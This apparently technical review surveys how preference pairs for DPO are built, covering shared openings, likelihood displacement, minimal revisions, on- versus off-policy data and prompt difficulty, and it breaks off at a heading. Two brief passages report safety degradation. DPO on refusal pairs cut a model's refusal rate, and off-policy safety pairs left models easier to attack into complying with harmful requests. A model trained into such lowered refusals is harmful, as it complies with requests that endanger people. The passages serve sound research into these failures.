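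The table shows a pattern that the average obscures. It gives tree search's lead in points on prompts with four and five constraints, averaged over the four comparisons at each margin.

| Margin in constraints | IFEval | Four-constraint test | Six-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Shared openings helped most when the margin was narrow. This makes sense because irrelevant differences outnumber relevant ones by the most in narrow pairs, and a shared opening removes some of the irrelevant ones. On training prompts with six constraints, tree search won all eight comparisons on IFEval, but its lead did not grow as the margin narrowed to two, the smallest in that group.

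The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the shared opening. Unlike rejection sampling, tree search also directs effort towards promising branches and uses a self-evaluation that favors responses that stay on topic. Pairing responses from distant branches of the same trees would have kept these features and removed most of the shared text.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the gain does not justify the complexity of tree search in ordinary settings. Each expansion requires 16 completions, so after four expansions tree search has used as many as rejection sampling, which uses 64 per prompt. They think tree search might be useful where correctness is hard to measure, because its results varied less with the scores of the two responses.

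### When both responses lose probability

Making two responses more alike also risks making the chosen response less likely even as the DPO loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Training OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

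The cause is how a model predicts its next word. It represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and each possible word also has a vector. The more closely a word's vector matches the hidden embedding, the more likely the word is. A training step that favors "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If the two words are similar, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors have in common, including their negative meaning.

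The effect appears in an example with two invented dimensions, negation and emphasis, where "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). The step then points in the direction (−0.2, −1), and each word's score changes by the dot product of its vector with this direction.

| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.20 | 60% | 52.6% |
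| Never | −1.24 | 5% | 1.6% |
| Yes | +0.20 | 35% | 45.8% |

The model has learned the preference, since "No" is now about 34 times as likely as "Never", up from 12 times. But both words became less likely, and "Yes" gained the probability they lost.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden embeddings at every token of the chosen response and $H_l$ for the same sum in the rejected one. Then

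$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. When three models were trained on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in subsets with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so two responses can differ in wording and still be similar in the way that does predict it.

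In the most serious case, safety training made a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

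For general instruction-following, the same researchers suspect that displacement is often harmless, since DPO works well there. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 during DPO, but that of the most affected token in a response typically fell by about 10. A few outlier tokens cause much of the displacement, so a response can become far less likely even though the probabilities of most of its tokens change relatively little.

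Besides similarity within a pair, another suspected cause is spillover between pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this effect, in which training on one pair changes the probability of related responses in others.

### Do shared openings make displacement worse?

The CHES formula gives a partial answer. Let *P* be the summed embeddings of the shared opening, and *A* and *B* those of the chosen and rejected endings. Then $H_w = P + A$ and $H_l = P + B$, and the score becomes

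$$\text{CHES}=(P+A)\cdot(B-A).$$

A long opening makes *P* large, but *P* affects the measure only through its product with the difference between the endings. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models point in broadly similar directions, so this product tends to be positive when the rejected ending is longer and negative when the chosen one is. By this measure, a shared opening amplifies the effect of the endings but does not cause displacement by itself.

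Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, examine where in a response the probability is lost. They analyze two responses that differ in a single token, under the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the predictions at each position directly. After one DPO step, the chosen response changes as follows:

- the shared tokens before the difference keep their probability;
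- the differing token becomes more likely;
- the shared tokens after the difference become less likely.

The last result also assumes that the model assigns a higher probability to the later words after the chosen token than after the rejected one. Training against the rejected response then lowers the probability of these words in a context almost identical to that of the chosen response. The chosen response loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

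Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. The chosen answer became more likely when the two answers were just "Positive." and "Negative.", but less likely when both continued with "sentiment". Its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". None of the tests used a shared opening without a shared ending, so only the theory covers that case. In a real network, the probability of the shared opening can also change, because it depends on the same parameters as the endings.

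The pairs from tree search avoid the pattern that caused the problem, because the two responses continue freely after the split and seldom repeat each other word for word. Kim and colleagues do not report how the probabilities changed, but their IFEval scores show no sign of damage.

### Changing one response as little as possible

A more direct way to isolate a difference is to correct only the flaw in a flawed response. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some researchers want the largest possible quality gap between the two responses, while others want minimal differences. These aims need not conflict, because changing a few words can determine whether a response meets several constraints. Response B in the library example would meet three more constraints if it had one sentence in capitals, two more exclamation marks and a pair of parentheses.

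*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo improved each answer with as few changes as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

They compared this dataset with three others on the same prompts. The overlap in the table is the percentage of distinct tokens across the two responses that appear in both. The gains are in points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45 on this benchmark.

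| Chosen response | Rejected response | Overlap | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43.1 | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | 39.1 | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Better of two answers by other models | Worse of the two | 18.1 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| New answer by GPT-4 Turbo | Llama's answer | 24.4 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

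The first and last rows have the same rejected responses, and the same author wrote the chosen ones, but training on revisions improved Llama while training on new answers made it worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between the new answers and the rejected responses. Revisions are also closer to what Llama would write, which may explain part of their advantage.

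With plain DPO, however, revisions did worse than choosing between two of Llama's own answers. They did better only with APO-zero, a loss that separately raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. This is consistent with the risk of displacement, since the revisions are probably better than Llama's usual answers and making them less likely would do more harm. On held-out pairs from all four datasets, log-ratios under DPO were at first similar to those under APO-zero but later fell.

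The evidence is weaker than the 7.65 points suggest. Each gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, and on a later version of the benchmark, revisions led by only 0.6 points with APO-zero. Many of the revisions were also extensive, since the overlap was 43 percent, compared with 39 percent for two independent answers. MixEval-Hard mainly tests knowledge and reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about following exact instructions.

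*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested revision on instruction-following. Its example is a request for a story that ends with a given sentence. Two independent samples might retell *Little Red Riding Hood* and *Hansel and Gretel*, and the model could learn to prefer one story over the other instead of learning that the ending matters.

In SPaR, one copy of a model writes responses and a second copy judges and revises them. If a response fails, the second copy writes several corrections, judges them, and revises the failures again until one succeeds. This is a tree search too, but each node is a complete response. DPO then trains the first copy to prefer the successful correction to the original failure.

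Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 77.9 across the four IFEval accuracies. Initial SFT brought the average to 78.0, and three rounds of SPaR then raised it to 81.8. Self-Rewarding, in which the model judges its own independent samples, reached 79.3. Removing the revised pairs lowered SPaR's strict per-prompt accuracy by 2.6 points.

Two small experiments isolate the effect better. In one, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, in either lowercase or capitals. The rejected response was in lowercase and had the wrong number of letters. Cheng and colleagues wrote the correct response in lowercase for one dataset and in capitals for the other. After training on the dataset with capitals, the model quickly learned to write capitals but counted less well than after training on the lowercase one. In the other experiment, stories had to begin and end with given sentences, and the rejected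 response lacked one of them. Training on pairs that told the same story improved the model, while training on pairs with different stories left it worse than before.

If the missing sentence is the first one, the two responses differ at the start and then share the whole story, which is the pattern that worried Yuan and colleagues. The model still improved on the task, so displacement, if it occurred, did not stop the model from learning the requirement.

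### Shared openings or small revisions?

Two responses from tree search share an opening, so a model can't learn from the pair about a constraint that the opening has already settled, such as a required first sentence. A revision can correct a flaw anywhere and leave the rest of the text unchanged, whereas two branches of a tree may tell different stories after the split. A revision therefore isolates the difference better when the prompt has one late requirement, such as a closing sentence.

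Tree search has the advantage that the model being trained writes both responses and a program can choose the pairs. Revision needs a model that can find the flaw and fix it without changing much else, and SPaR needed repeated attempts because a single revision often failed. Revised pairs also tend to share more text after the first difference, where the terms in the DPO loss no longer cancel exactly.

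A change to the loss could reduce that problem. *GAW-PO* (2026) weights each token of the rejected response separately, lowering the weight where penalizing the token would interfere with preferred behavior. In the story experiment, such a method should ideally avoid penalizing the shared story.

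## Should the responses come from the model being trained?

Suppose a model often forgets to put the second sentence of the library notice in capitals. Some of its own responses contain this mistake and some don't, so on-policy pairs correct a mistake the model actually makes. If another model wrote the rejected response, it may contain flaws that the model being trained hardly ever produces, and making very unlikely text even less likely changes little.

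However, a model's own responses can be no better than the best it can already write. A stronger model might write a notice that meets all four constraints and also reads well. Its notice would probably also differ in irrelevant ways, such as having a bold title or a closing offer of help, and the model being trained could learn to copy those features instead.

### Mixing on-policy and off-policy responses

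For each prompt, He and colleagues formed pairs from their four on-policy and four off-policy responses in several ways, always with four pairs per prompt and the same distribution of margins. Pairing one on-policy response with each of the four off-policy ones worked best, beating purely off-policy pairs by an average of 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56. In their step-by-step test, switching to mixed pairs raised the average from 43.96 to 44.61, about half the gain from requiring high scores.

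*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) combines on-policy and off-policy data in equal parts without increasing the number of pairs. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and loose per-prompt accuracy on IFEval.

| Model | Dataset | AlpacaEval 2: off-policy | On-policy | Half and half | IFEval: off-policy | On-policy | Half and half |
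|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 35.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | HelpSteer2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 33.5 | 36.4 | 40.9 |

The mixture did best in all four comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and in three of four on IFEval. The IFEval scores should be compared only with others in this table. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 44.0 here but at 71.7 in the study by Kim and colleagues, so the test settings must differ.

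Li and Khashabi also sorted the AlpacaEval requests by task. With Llama, on-policy data led off-policy data by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but trailed by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. They conclude that on-policy data suits tasks with objectively correct answers. However, on-policy data did worse in three of four comparisons on IFEval, which tests constraints that can also be checked objectively. The task differences are also uncertain, because AlpacaEval has only 805 requests across 16 categories.

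### When the source gives away the label

In He's mixed pairs, either source could supply the better response. The Tülu model's answers averaged only about a quarter of a point higher on the judge's scale than those of the other 16 models, so each source probably won often. The researchers then built two datasets in which the source predicted the label. In one, all chosen responses were on-policy and all rejected ones were off-policy. The other had the reverse. The table also includes the untrained model's scores. WildBench, like ArenaHard, uses an LLM judge to score answers to real user requests, while LiveBench has questions with verifiable answers.

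| Chosen | Rejected | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source | The other source | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |
| Before training | – | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |

He and colleagues call the result in the third row a catastrophic collapse. Compared with the untrained model, however, the two judged scores hardly changed, and the main loss was five points on LiveBench. The on-policy chosen responses also lowered the LiveBench score, although they raised the other two.

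They attribute this to a shortcut. All on-policy responses come from one model and share its habits, so the model in training can tell chosen from rejected responses by style, without learning about quality. Pan's formula for the model with the lowest DPO loss gives a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose 80 percent of the chosen responses and 40 percent of the rejected ones are good. Suppose also that the other models end 95 percent of their responses with an offer of help, the model in training ends 5 percent of its responses that way, and this habit is unrelated to quality.

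| | Good response | Offer of help, off-policy always chosen | Offer of help, each source chosen half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen responses | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| Share of rejected responses | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Factor by which the odds change, β = 1 | 6 | 361 | 1 |

With one-sided pairs, the loss rewards the offer of help far more strongly than quality, while the offer has no effect when the pairs are balanced. Once a model has learned to tell chosen from rejected responses by such a habit, the pairs also carry less weight in the DPO gradient, which leaves little training signal for quality.

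Besides a single phrase, a response's probability could act as a cue. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that, on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, all its starting models assigned higher probabilities to their own responses than to off-policy ones. Training a model against its own responses therefore lowers the probability of text that was relatively likely under the starting model.

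*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found more direct signs of a shortcut in safety training. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps. A linear classifier, one of the simplest ways to sort data into two groups, could separate the chosen and rejected responses with almost no overlap. When the model being trained wrote both responses and a reward model picked the better one, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped.

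The researchers then tried to make the trained models comply with harmful requests. The table averages the results over six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Source of the responses | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o chosen, own response rejected | 54% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 6 models | 28% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 22% |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14% |

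Matching the chosen and rejected responses in length or in relevance to the prompt did not solve the problem, and neither did removing formatting marks. These checks used human-chosen responses instead of GPT-4o's, but the two had led to similarly unsafe models. If a shortcut was responsible, it was subtler than any of these features.

However, the pairs with GPT-4o were also labeled differently. The researchers treated GPT-4o's response as better by default, but used a reward model to compare the smaller model's own responses. If both GPT-4o and the smaller model refuse a harmful request, the smaller model can learn little about safety from the pair, whatever its style. The same methods produced almost equal scores on five general benchmarks, but these mostly test knowledge and common sense, so the effect on instruction-following remains unclear.

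Preference pairs can work well even when one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. Geng's pairs did so with chosen responses from Qwen's 3B model and rejected responses from its 1.5B model. The two models belong to the same family and probably write in similar styles, so a model that learns to tell their responses apart may mostly be learning about quality. Neither was the model being trained, so the pairs also did not train it against its own responses.

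### When the rejected responses cancel out

Pan and colleagues studied the arrangement that did worst in He's experiment, with off-policy chosen responses and on-policy rejected ones, but they had the model write new rejected responses as training proceeded. They show that this form of online DPO comes close to SFT on the chosen responses.

The derivation starts from the sigmoid weight in the DPO gradient, σ(*z*), which is approximately 1/2 + *z*/4 when *z* is near zero. Here *z* is β times a difference in log-ratios, so with a small β the weight stays close to 1/2, at least early in training. With a constant weight, one can average the chosen and rejected terms of the gradient separately.

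The rejected term then averages to zero, because the model draws the rejected responses from its own current distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so their changes add up to zero. Suppose a model with a single parameter, the log-odds of A over B, writes response A 70 percent of the time and response B 30 percent. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.3 for A and −0.7 for B. A is rejected more often, but each rejection of B has a larger effect, so the average gradient is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

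What remains is the chosen term, which is the gradient of the SFT loss. The *z*/4 part of the approximation adds a penalty for drifting from the reference model, written $D_{\text{KL}}$:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

The approximation fails once the model separates a pair clearly. With β at 0.1 and log-ratios that differ by 29, the true weight is about 0.05, but the approximation gives about −0.2, and a negative weight would reverse the direction of training.

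In the experiment, Pan and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model on their best chosen responses, using either online DPO or SFT.

| Dataset | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 12.7 | 74.3 |
| Open Assistant 2 | SFT | 18.7 | 71.5 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Online DPO | 19.0 | 71.8 |
| UltraFeedback | SFT | 35.8 | 74.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Online DPO | 37.6 | 74.5 |

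The scores are close, although SFT used twice the peak learning rate. Online DPO was slightly ahead each time, by 1.8 points at most.

With fixed rejected responses of the worst quality, the same chosen UltraFeedback responses had led to scores of 36.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 77.4 on IFEval. Fresh on-policy rejected responses did as well on open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) but lost the whole gain on exact instructions (IFEval). This fits the theory, since rejected responses whose effects cancel out can't teach the model which mistakes to avoid.

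### Why did a similar arrangement collapse?

Differences in the training settings probably don't explain why Pan's model improved on AlpacaEval 2 while He's model stagnated. Both studies started from the same model and used the same β (0.1) and peak learning rate. Pan's group made two passes through the data and He's group made one, so overtraining should have hurt Pan's model more.

The quality of the chosen responses is hard to compare between the two studies because Pan et al. scored it with a reward model and He et al. used an LLM judge. Still, low quality probably didn't cause He et al.'s result, since high-scoring off-policy responses are unlikely to be much worse than the Tülu model's own.

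Fixed rejected responses are a more plausible cause. At the first step, fixed and fresh rejected responses have the same effect because the model has not changed yet. Once the model stops writing in its old style, fresh rejected responses no longer have that style either. A fixed dataset still contains responses in the old style, so training keeps pushing the model away from its starting point, even when this no longer improves its answers.

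He and colleagues also selected low-scoring on-policy responses, so their experiment does not meet the conditions of Pan's theorem, where the cancellation requires an unselected sample. Selection should help the model learn which flaws to avoid. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO made Llama worse when it trained Llama to prefer new answers by GPT-4 Turbo over its own, which fits the explanation based on fixed responses.

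This evidence is inconclusive because the two studies share no benchmark for these runs. A direct test would hold the chosen responses constant and compare fixed with freshly generated rejected responses, both with and without selection for low scores.

### Adding a small share of on-policy data

Pan and colleagues also tested a less extreme mixture. For 10 or 20 percent of the UltraFeedback prompts, the model wrote eight responses, and a reward model picked the best. If this response beat the original chosen response, it became the chosen response and the original chosen response became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the original rejected response. The model's response could therefore be either chosen or rejected, and it was always paired with a response that had already been preferred to another.

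| Average chosen score in the original data | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0% | 34.5 | 76.9 |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4 | 76.7 |
| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2 | 76.2 |
| −4.18 | 0% | 25.8 | 76.5 |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7 | 76.3 |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4 | 76.5 |

When the chosen responses were good, making 10 percent of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.9 points, and increasing the share to 20 percent brought no further gain. IFEval scores did not improve with any mixture. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data increase the benefit of good chosen responses but cannot make up for poor ones.

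The gain with poorer responses may be even smaller than it looks. The scores in the fourth row match those the paper lists elsewhere for chosen responses averaging −4.90. For chosen responses averaging −4.18, it lists 26.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 75.8 on IFEval. Compared with those scores, the mixtures would add at most one point on AlpacaEval 2 but slightly improve IFEval.

The procedure closely follows the recipe for Tülu 3, which generates a batch of on-policy responses before training and mixes them with off-policy data. This avoids generating and scoring new responses throughout training. Some newer recipes use on-policy data alone. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents to do online research, has its SFT model attempt each task several times. It then pairs each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst and keeps the roughly 21,000 pairs whose scores differ. Each attempt is a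 whole sequence of actions, so the result may not carry over to single responses.

Developers who rely on off-policy data can instead give more weight to responses that the current model is likely to write, which Song calls policy-aware reweighting. This reduces the mismatch between the data and the model, but the model may learn most from unfamiliar responses. When Li and Khashabi selected subsets of UltraFeedback for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing pairs with high rewards generally led to better AlpacaEval results than choosing pairs to which the model assigned high probability. Adding on-policy data to the best 40 percent of the off-policy pairs improved the results further.

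### Do more varied responses help?

Off-policy data might help simply because several models write more varied responses than one does. Li and Khashabi tested this by making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses more varied. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 26.9 to 26.2 percent. Asking the model for a response unlike its previous ones lowered the win rate to 21.4 percent, below the untrained model's 24.4.

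They attribute this to lower quality, since the average reward fell from −9.4 to about −10.8 with either method. But the two methods' win rates after training differed by almost five points despite nearly equal rewards, so something else must also matter. The half-and-half mixture had a much higher average reward of −3.4, so its advantage could come from better responses rather than greater variety.

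The number of source models has a similarly uncertain effect. In the safety experiments of *More is Less*, using responses from 11 models instead of 6 made four of the six trained models safer and two slightly less safe. The added models were GPT-4o and four larger open models, so quality changed along with variety. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compared 14 preference datasets, suggests that rating different aspects of a response separately may matter more than the quality of the models that generated it.

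Variety can also mean that the chosen and rejected responses differ for several reasons. In *PopAlign*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) created six pairs of responses for each UltraFeedback prompt, building each pair in a different way. They assumed, without scoring the responses, that the method expected to work better had produced the better one. They checked this by asking GPT-4 to compare the responses in a sample of 200.

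| What produced the difference | GPT-4 preferred the chosen response |
|---|---|
| A positive or negative prefix before the response | 75.5% |
| Good or bad examples in the prompt | 76.5% |
| Thinking first about how to answer well or badly | 91.5% |
| A larger or smaller model of the same series | 88.0% |
| A higher-ranked or lower-ranked model | 84.0% |
| A revised or original answer | 55.5% |

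Training on all six kinds of pairs raised Yi-6B-Chat's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.8 to 19.0 percent. Pairs that used only prefixes raised it to 16.9 percent, and the original UltraFeedback labels raised it to 15.8 percent. The full mixture also did better than any single method on ArenaHard and on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations. On a separate test of helpfulness, though, the pairs based on thinking first did better alone than the full mixture did. These pairs also had the most reliable labels.

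The pairs that contrast model sizes are also relevant to the source shortcut, because Yi-34B-Chat wrote the chosen responses and Yi-6B-Chat, the model being trained, wrote the rejected ones. Each pair again had an off-policy chosen response and a fixed on-policy rejected one, yet training on these pairs alone improved helpfulness. Both models came from the same series, as in Geng's Qwen pairs, which suggests that one-sided pairs are less risky when the responses are similar in style.

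More recent methods are designed to preserve variety without accepting worse responses. Preference training can concentrate a model's probability on a few favored kinds of answer, which is called mode collapse. The remedies Song describes include Verbalized Sampling, which prompts a model for several plausible responses and their likelihoods, and DivPO, which selects responses that are both good and rare. These methods mainly target diversity and creativity. For prompts with verifiable constraints, researchers could better isolate the effect of variety by varying the style of the responses while fixing the number of constraints they meet.

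## How hard should the training prompts be?

Adding two more constraints to the library prompt, such as a limit on word length and a "TL;DR" summary at the end, would make fully correct notices rarer. The simplest way to measure a prompt's difficulty is to count its constraints, which requires no model. But this treats all constraints as equally hard, although adding a summary is much easier than making every sentence longer than the one before.

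Another measure of difficulty is how well the model being trained does on the prompt, which researchers estimate by sampling several responses and averaging their scores. By this measure, a prompt can be hard for one model and easy for another. Some researchers instead look at how much different models' scores vary, which is only loosely related to difficulty. For example, scores of 8, 8, 7, 8 and 7 on one prompt have the same small variance as scores of 3, 3, 2, 3 and 2 on another, even though the second prompt is much harder for the models.

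Most experiments with DPO favor easy or moderately hard prompts, while reinforcement learning seems to benefit from adding constraints.

### Training on four, five or six constraints

Kim and colleagues varied the number of constraints per prompt while keeping the margin and number of training pairs constant. The chosen response always missed exactly one constraint. The table shows the percentage of test responses that met every constraint.

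| Source of pairs | Margin | Constraints in training prompt | IFEval | Four-constraint test | Six-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 3 | 4 | 79.7 | 38.4 | 14.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 3 | 5 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 14.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 3 | 6 | 77.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 2 | 4 | 79.4 | 39.2 | 14.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 2 | 5 | 78.6 | 37.7 | 13.6 |
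| Rejection sampling | 2 | 6 | 76.7 | 36.2 | 12.9 |
| Tree search | 3 | 4 | 78.9 | 39.0 | 14.4 |
| Tree search | 3 | 5 | 78.7 | 39.4 | 14.3 |
| Tree search | 3 | 6 | 78.1 | 38.6 | 14.5 |
| Tree search | 2 | 4 | 79.1 | 38.8 | 15.7 |
| Tree search | 2 | 5 | 77.5 | 38.9 | 15.2 |
| Tree search | 2 | 6 | 77.2 | 37.1 | 12.8 |

With rejection sampling, training on prompts with six constraints led to the lowest score on every test, including the one whose prompts also had six. Kim and colleagues conclude that moderately difficult prompts generalize better, whether the pairs are made by rejection sampling or tree search. With tree search and a margin of three, however, models trained on each of the three training sets scored almost the same on the six-constraint test. At a margin of two, training on six constraints was again a disadvantage.

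"Moderate" is also relative to the range tested. The easiest prompts had four constraints, so the experiment can't show whether prompts with two or three would have worked better. Even four constraints were hard for this model, which usually missed at least one before training.

### Difficulty or margin?

A fixed margin, counted in constraints, is a smaller share of the score when a prompt has more constraints, so the harder prompts in this experiment also had narrower relative margins. A rough check is possible because two rows for each source of pairs have the same relative margin of 0.5, one with a margin of two on four constraints and the other with three on six. With rejection sampling, training on the four-constraint prompts still gave scores 1.5 points higher on IFEval and 2.5 higher on the six-constraint test. With tree search, the differences were 1.0 and 1.2.

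Relative margin therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. The six-constraint pairs in this check have an even larger margin when it is measured in standard deviations. If the model meets each constraint half the time, their margin is about 2.4σ, compared with 2σ for the four-constraint pairs.

Dataset size is harder to rule out, since Kim and colleagues matched it only within each comparison. They used rejection sampling to build six-constraint pairs in which the chosen response met five constraints and the rejected one met two. These pairs gave an IFEval score of 77.8 in this experiment but 75.0 in the one on shared openings. This 2.8-point gap between two datasets of the same description is larger than the 1.9-point gap between four constraints and six.

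Some of their other results even favor hard prompts. When they mixed pairs with different margins, tree search on six-constraint prompts gave a score of 16.0 on the six-constraint test, compared with 15.2 for four-constraint prompts and 14.4 for five-constraint prompts. On IFEval, the six-constraint prompts gave 79.0, close to the 79.4 for four-constraint prompts. These datasets may also differ in size, but the scores suggest that a model can learn well from hard prompts if the pairs are varied enough.

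### Why hard prompts yield few pairs

Very hard prompts also produce fewer usable pairs, because the model seldom writes a response good enough to be the chosen one. A shortage arises when the model's successes cluster on a few prompts and it almost always fails on the rest. A low average success rate alone would not cause one. On the six-constraint test, the untrained model met every constraint in 7.3 percent of its responses. If every prompt had that chance of success, 64 samples would include at least one perfect response 99 percent of the time.

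*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* collected preference pairs by having five models respond to prompts with up to five constraints. The most successful model, Qwen-72B, met all the constraints on 26 percent of the prompts, and Llama3-8b did so on 6 percent. The fully correct responses were mostly to prompts with few constraints: 54 percent were to prompts with one and only 2 percent to prompts with five. If those two kinds of prompt were equally common, success was 27 times as likely with one constraint as with five.

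The models also tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones, so pooling their responses helped less than expected. Requiring the chosen response to be perfect can turn a collection of mixed difficulty into a dataset of mostly easy prompts. Accepting responses with one mistake would keep more of the hard prompts. For Llama3-8b, it raised the share of usable responses from 6 to 16 percent. Developers would probably lose little by doing this, since Kim found that chosen responses with one missed constraint work about as well as perfect ones.

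### Difficulty for the model in training

For open-ended requests, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten responses from the model to be trained, with a lower average meaning a harder prompt. They ranked the UltraFeedback prompts by difficulty, then trained one model on the hardest quarter and three others each on the same number of prompts, drawn at random from the rest. Each preference pair consisted of the best and worst of five on-policy responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the three random-sample runs averaged.

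| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts still improved all three models, but they helped Tülu and Mistral less. Those two models also did slightly better when the researchers dropped the hardest quarter of prompts from the full dataset. Training on only the easiest 30 percent of prompts improved results on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard.

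For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap almost disappears. The researchers attribute this to greater capacity, but the Tülu model has the same number of parameters and comes from the same base model. Llama's more extensive earlier training is a more likely reason. A prompt in the hardest quarter for Llama may also be easier in absolute terms, because each model has its own difficulty ranking.

The average reward measures more than difficulty. The Tülu model's answers averaged 1,502 characters after training on hard prompts and 2,112 after training on the others. The gap in win rate grows from 5.3 to 13.3 points without the correction for length. The hard prompts may therefore include many that call for short answers or led to them for some other reason. The ranking is still not arbitrary, since GPT-4o's estimates of difficulty, grouped into four levels, agreed with it in more than 85 percent of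 a sample, and rankings for different models correlated at about 0.68.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to make hard prompts more useful. Ordering the training data from easy to hard did not help. Nor did improving the chosen responses for hard prompts, either by sampling more or by generating them with Llama-3-70B. The Llama-3-70B responses should have helped if the only problem was a lack of good chosen responses. However, they were also off-policy, which may have introduced the stylistic shortcut that sometimes spoils such pairs.

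### Prompts on which models agree

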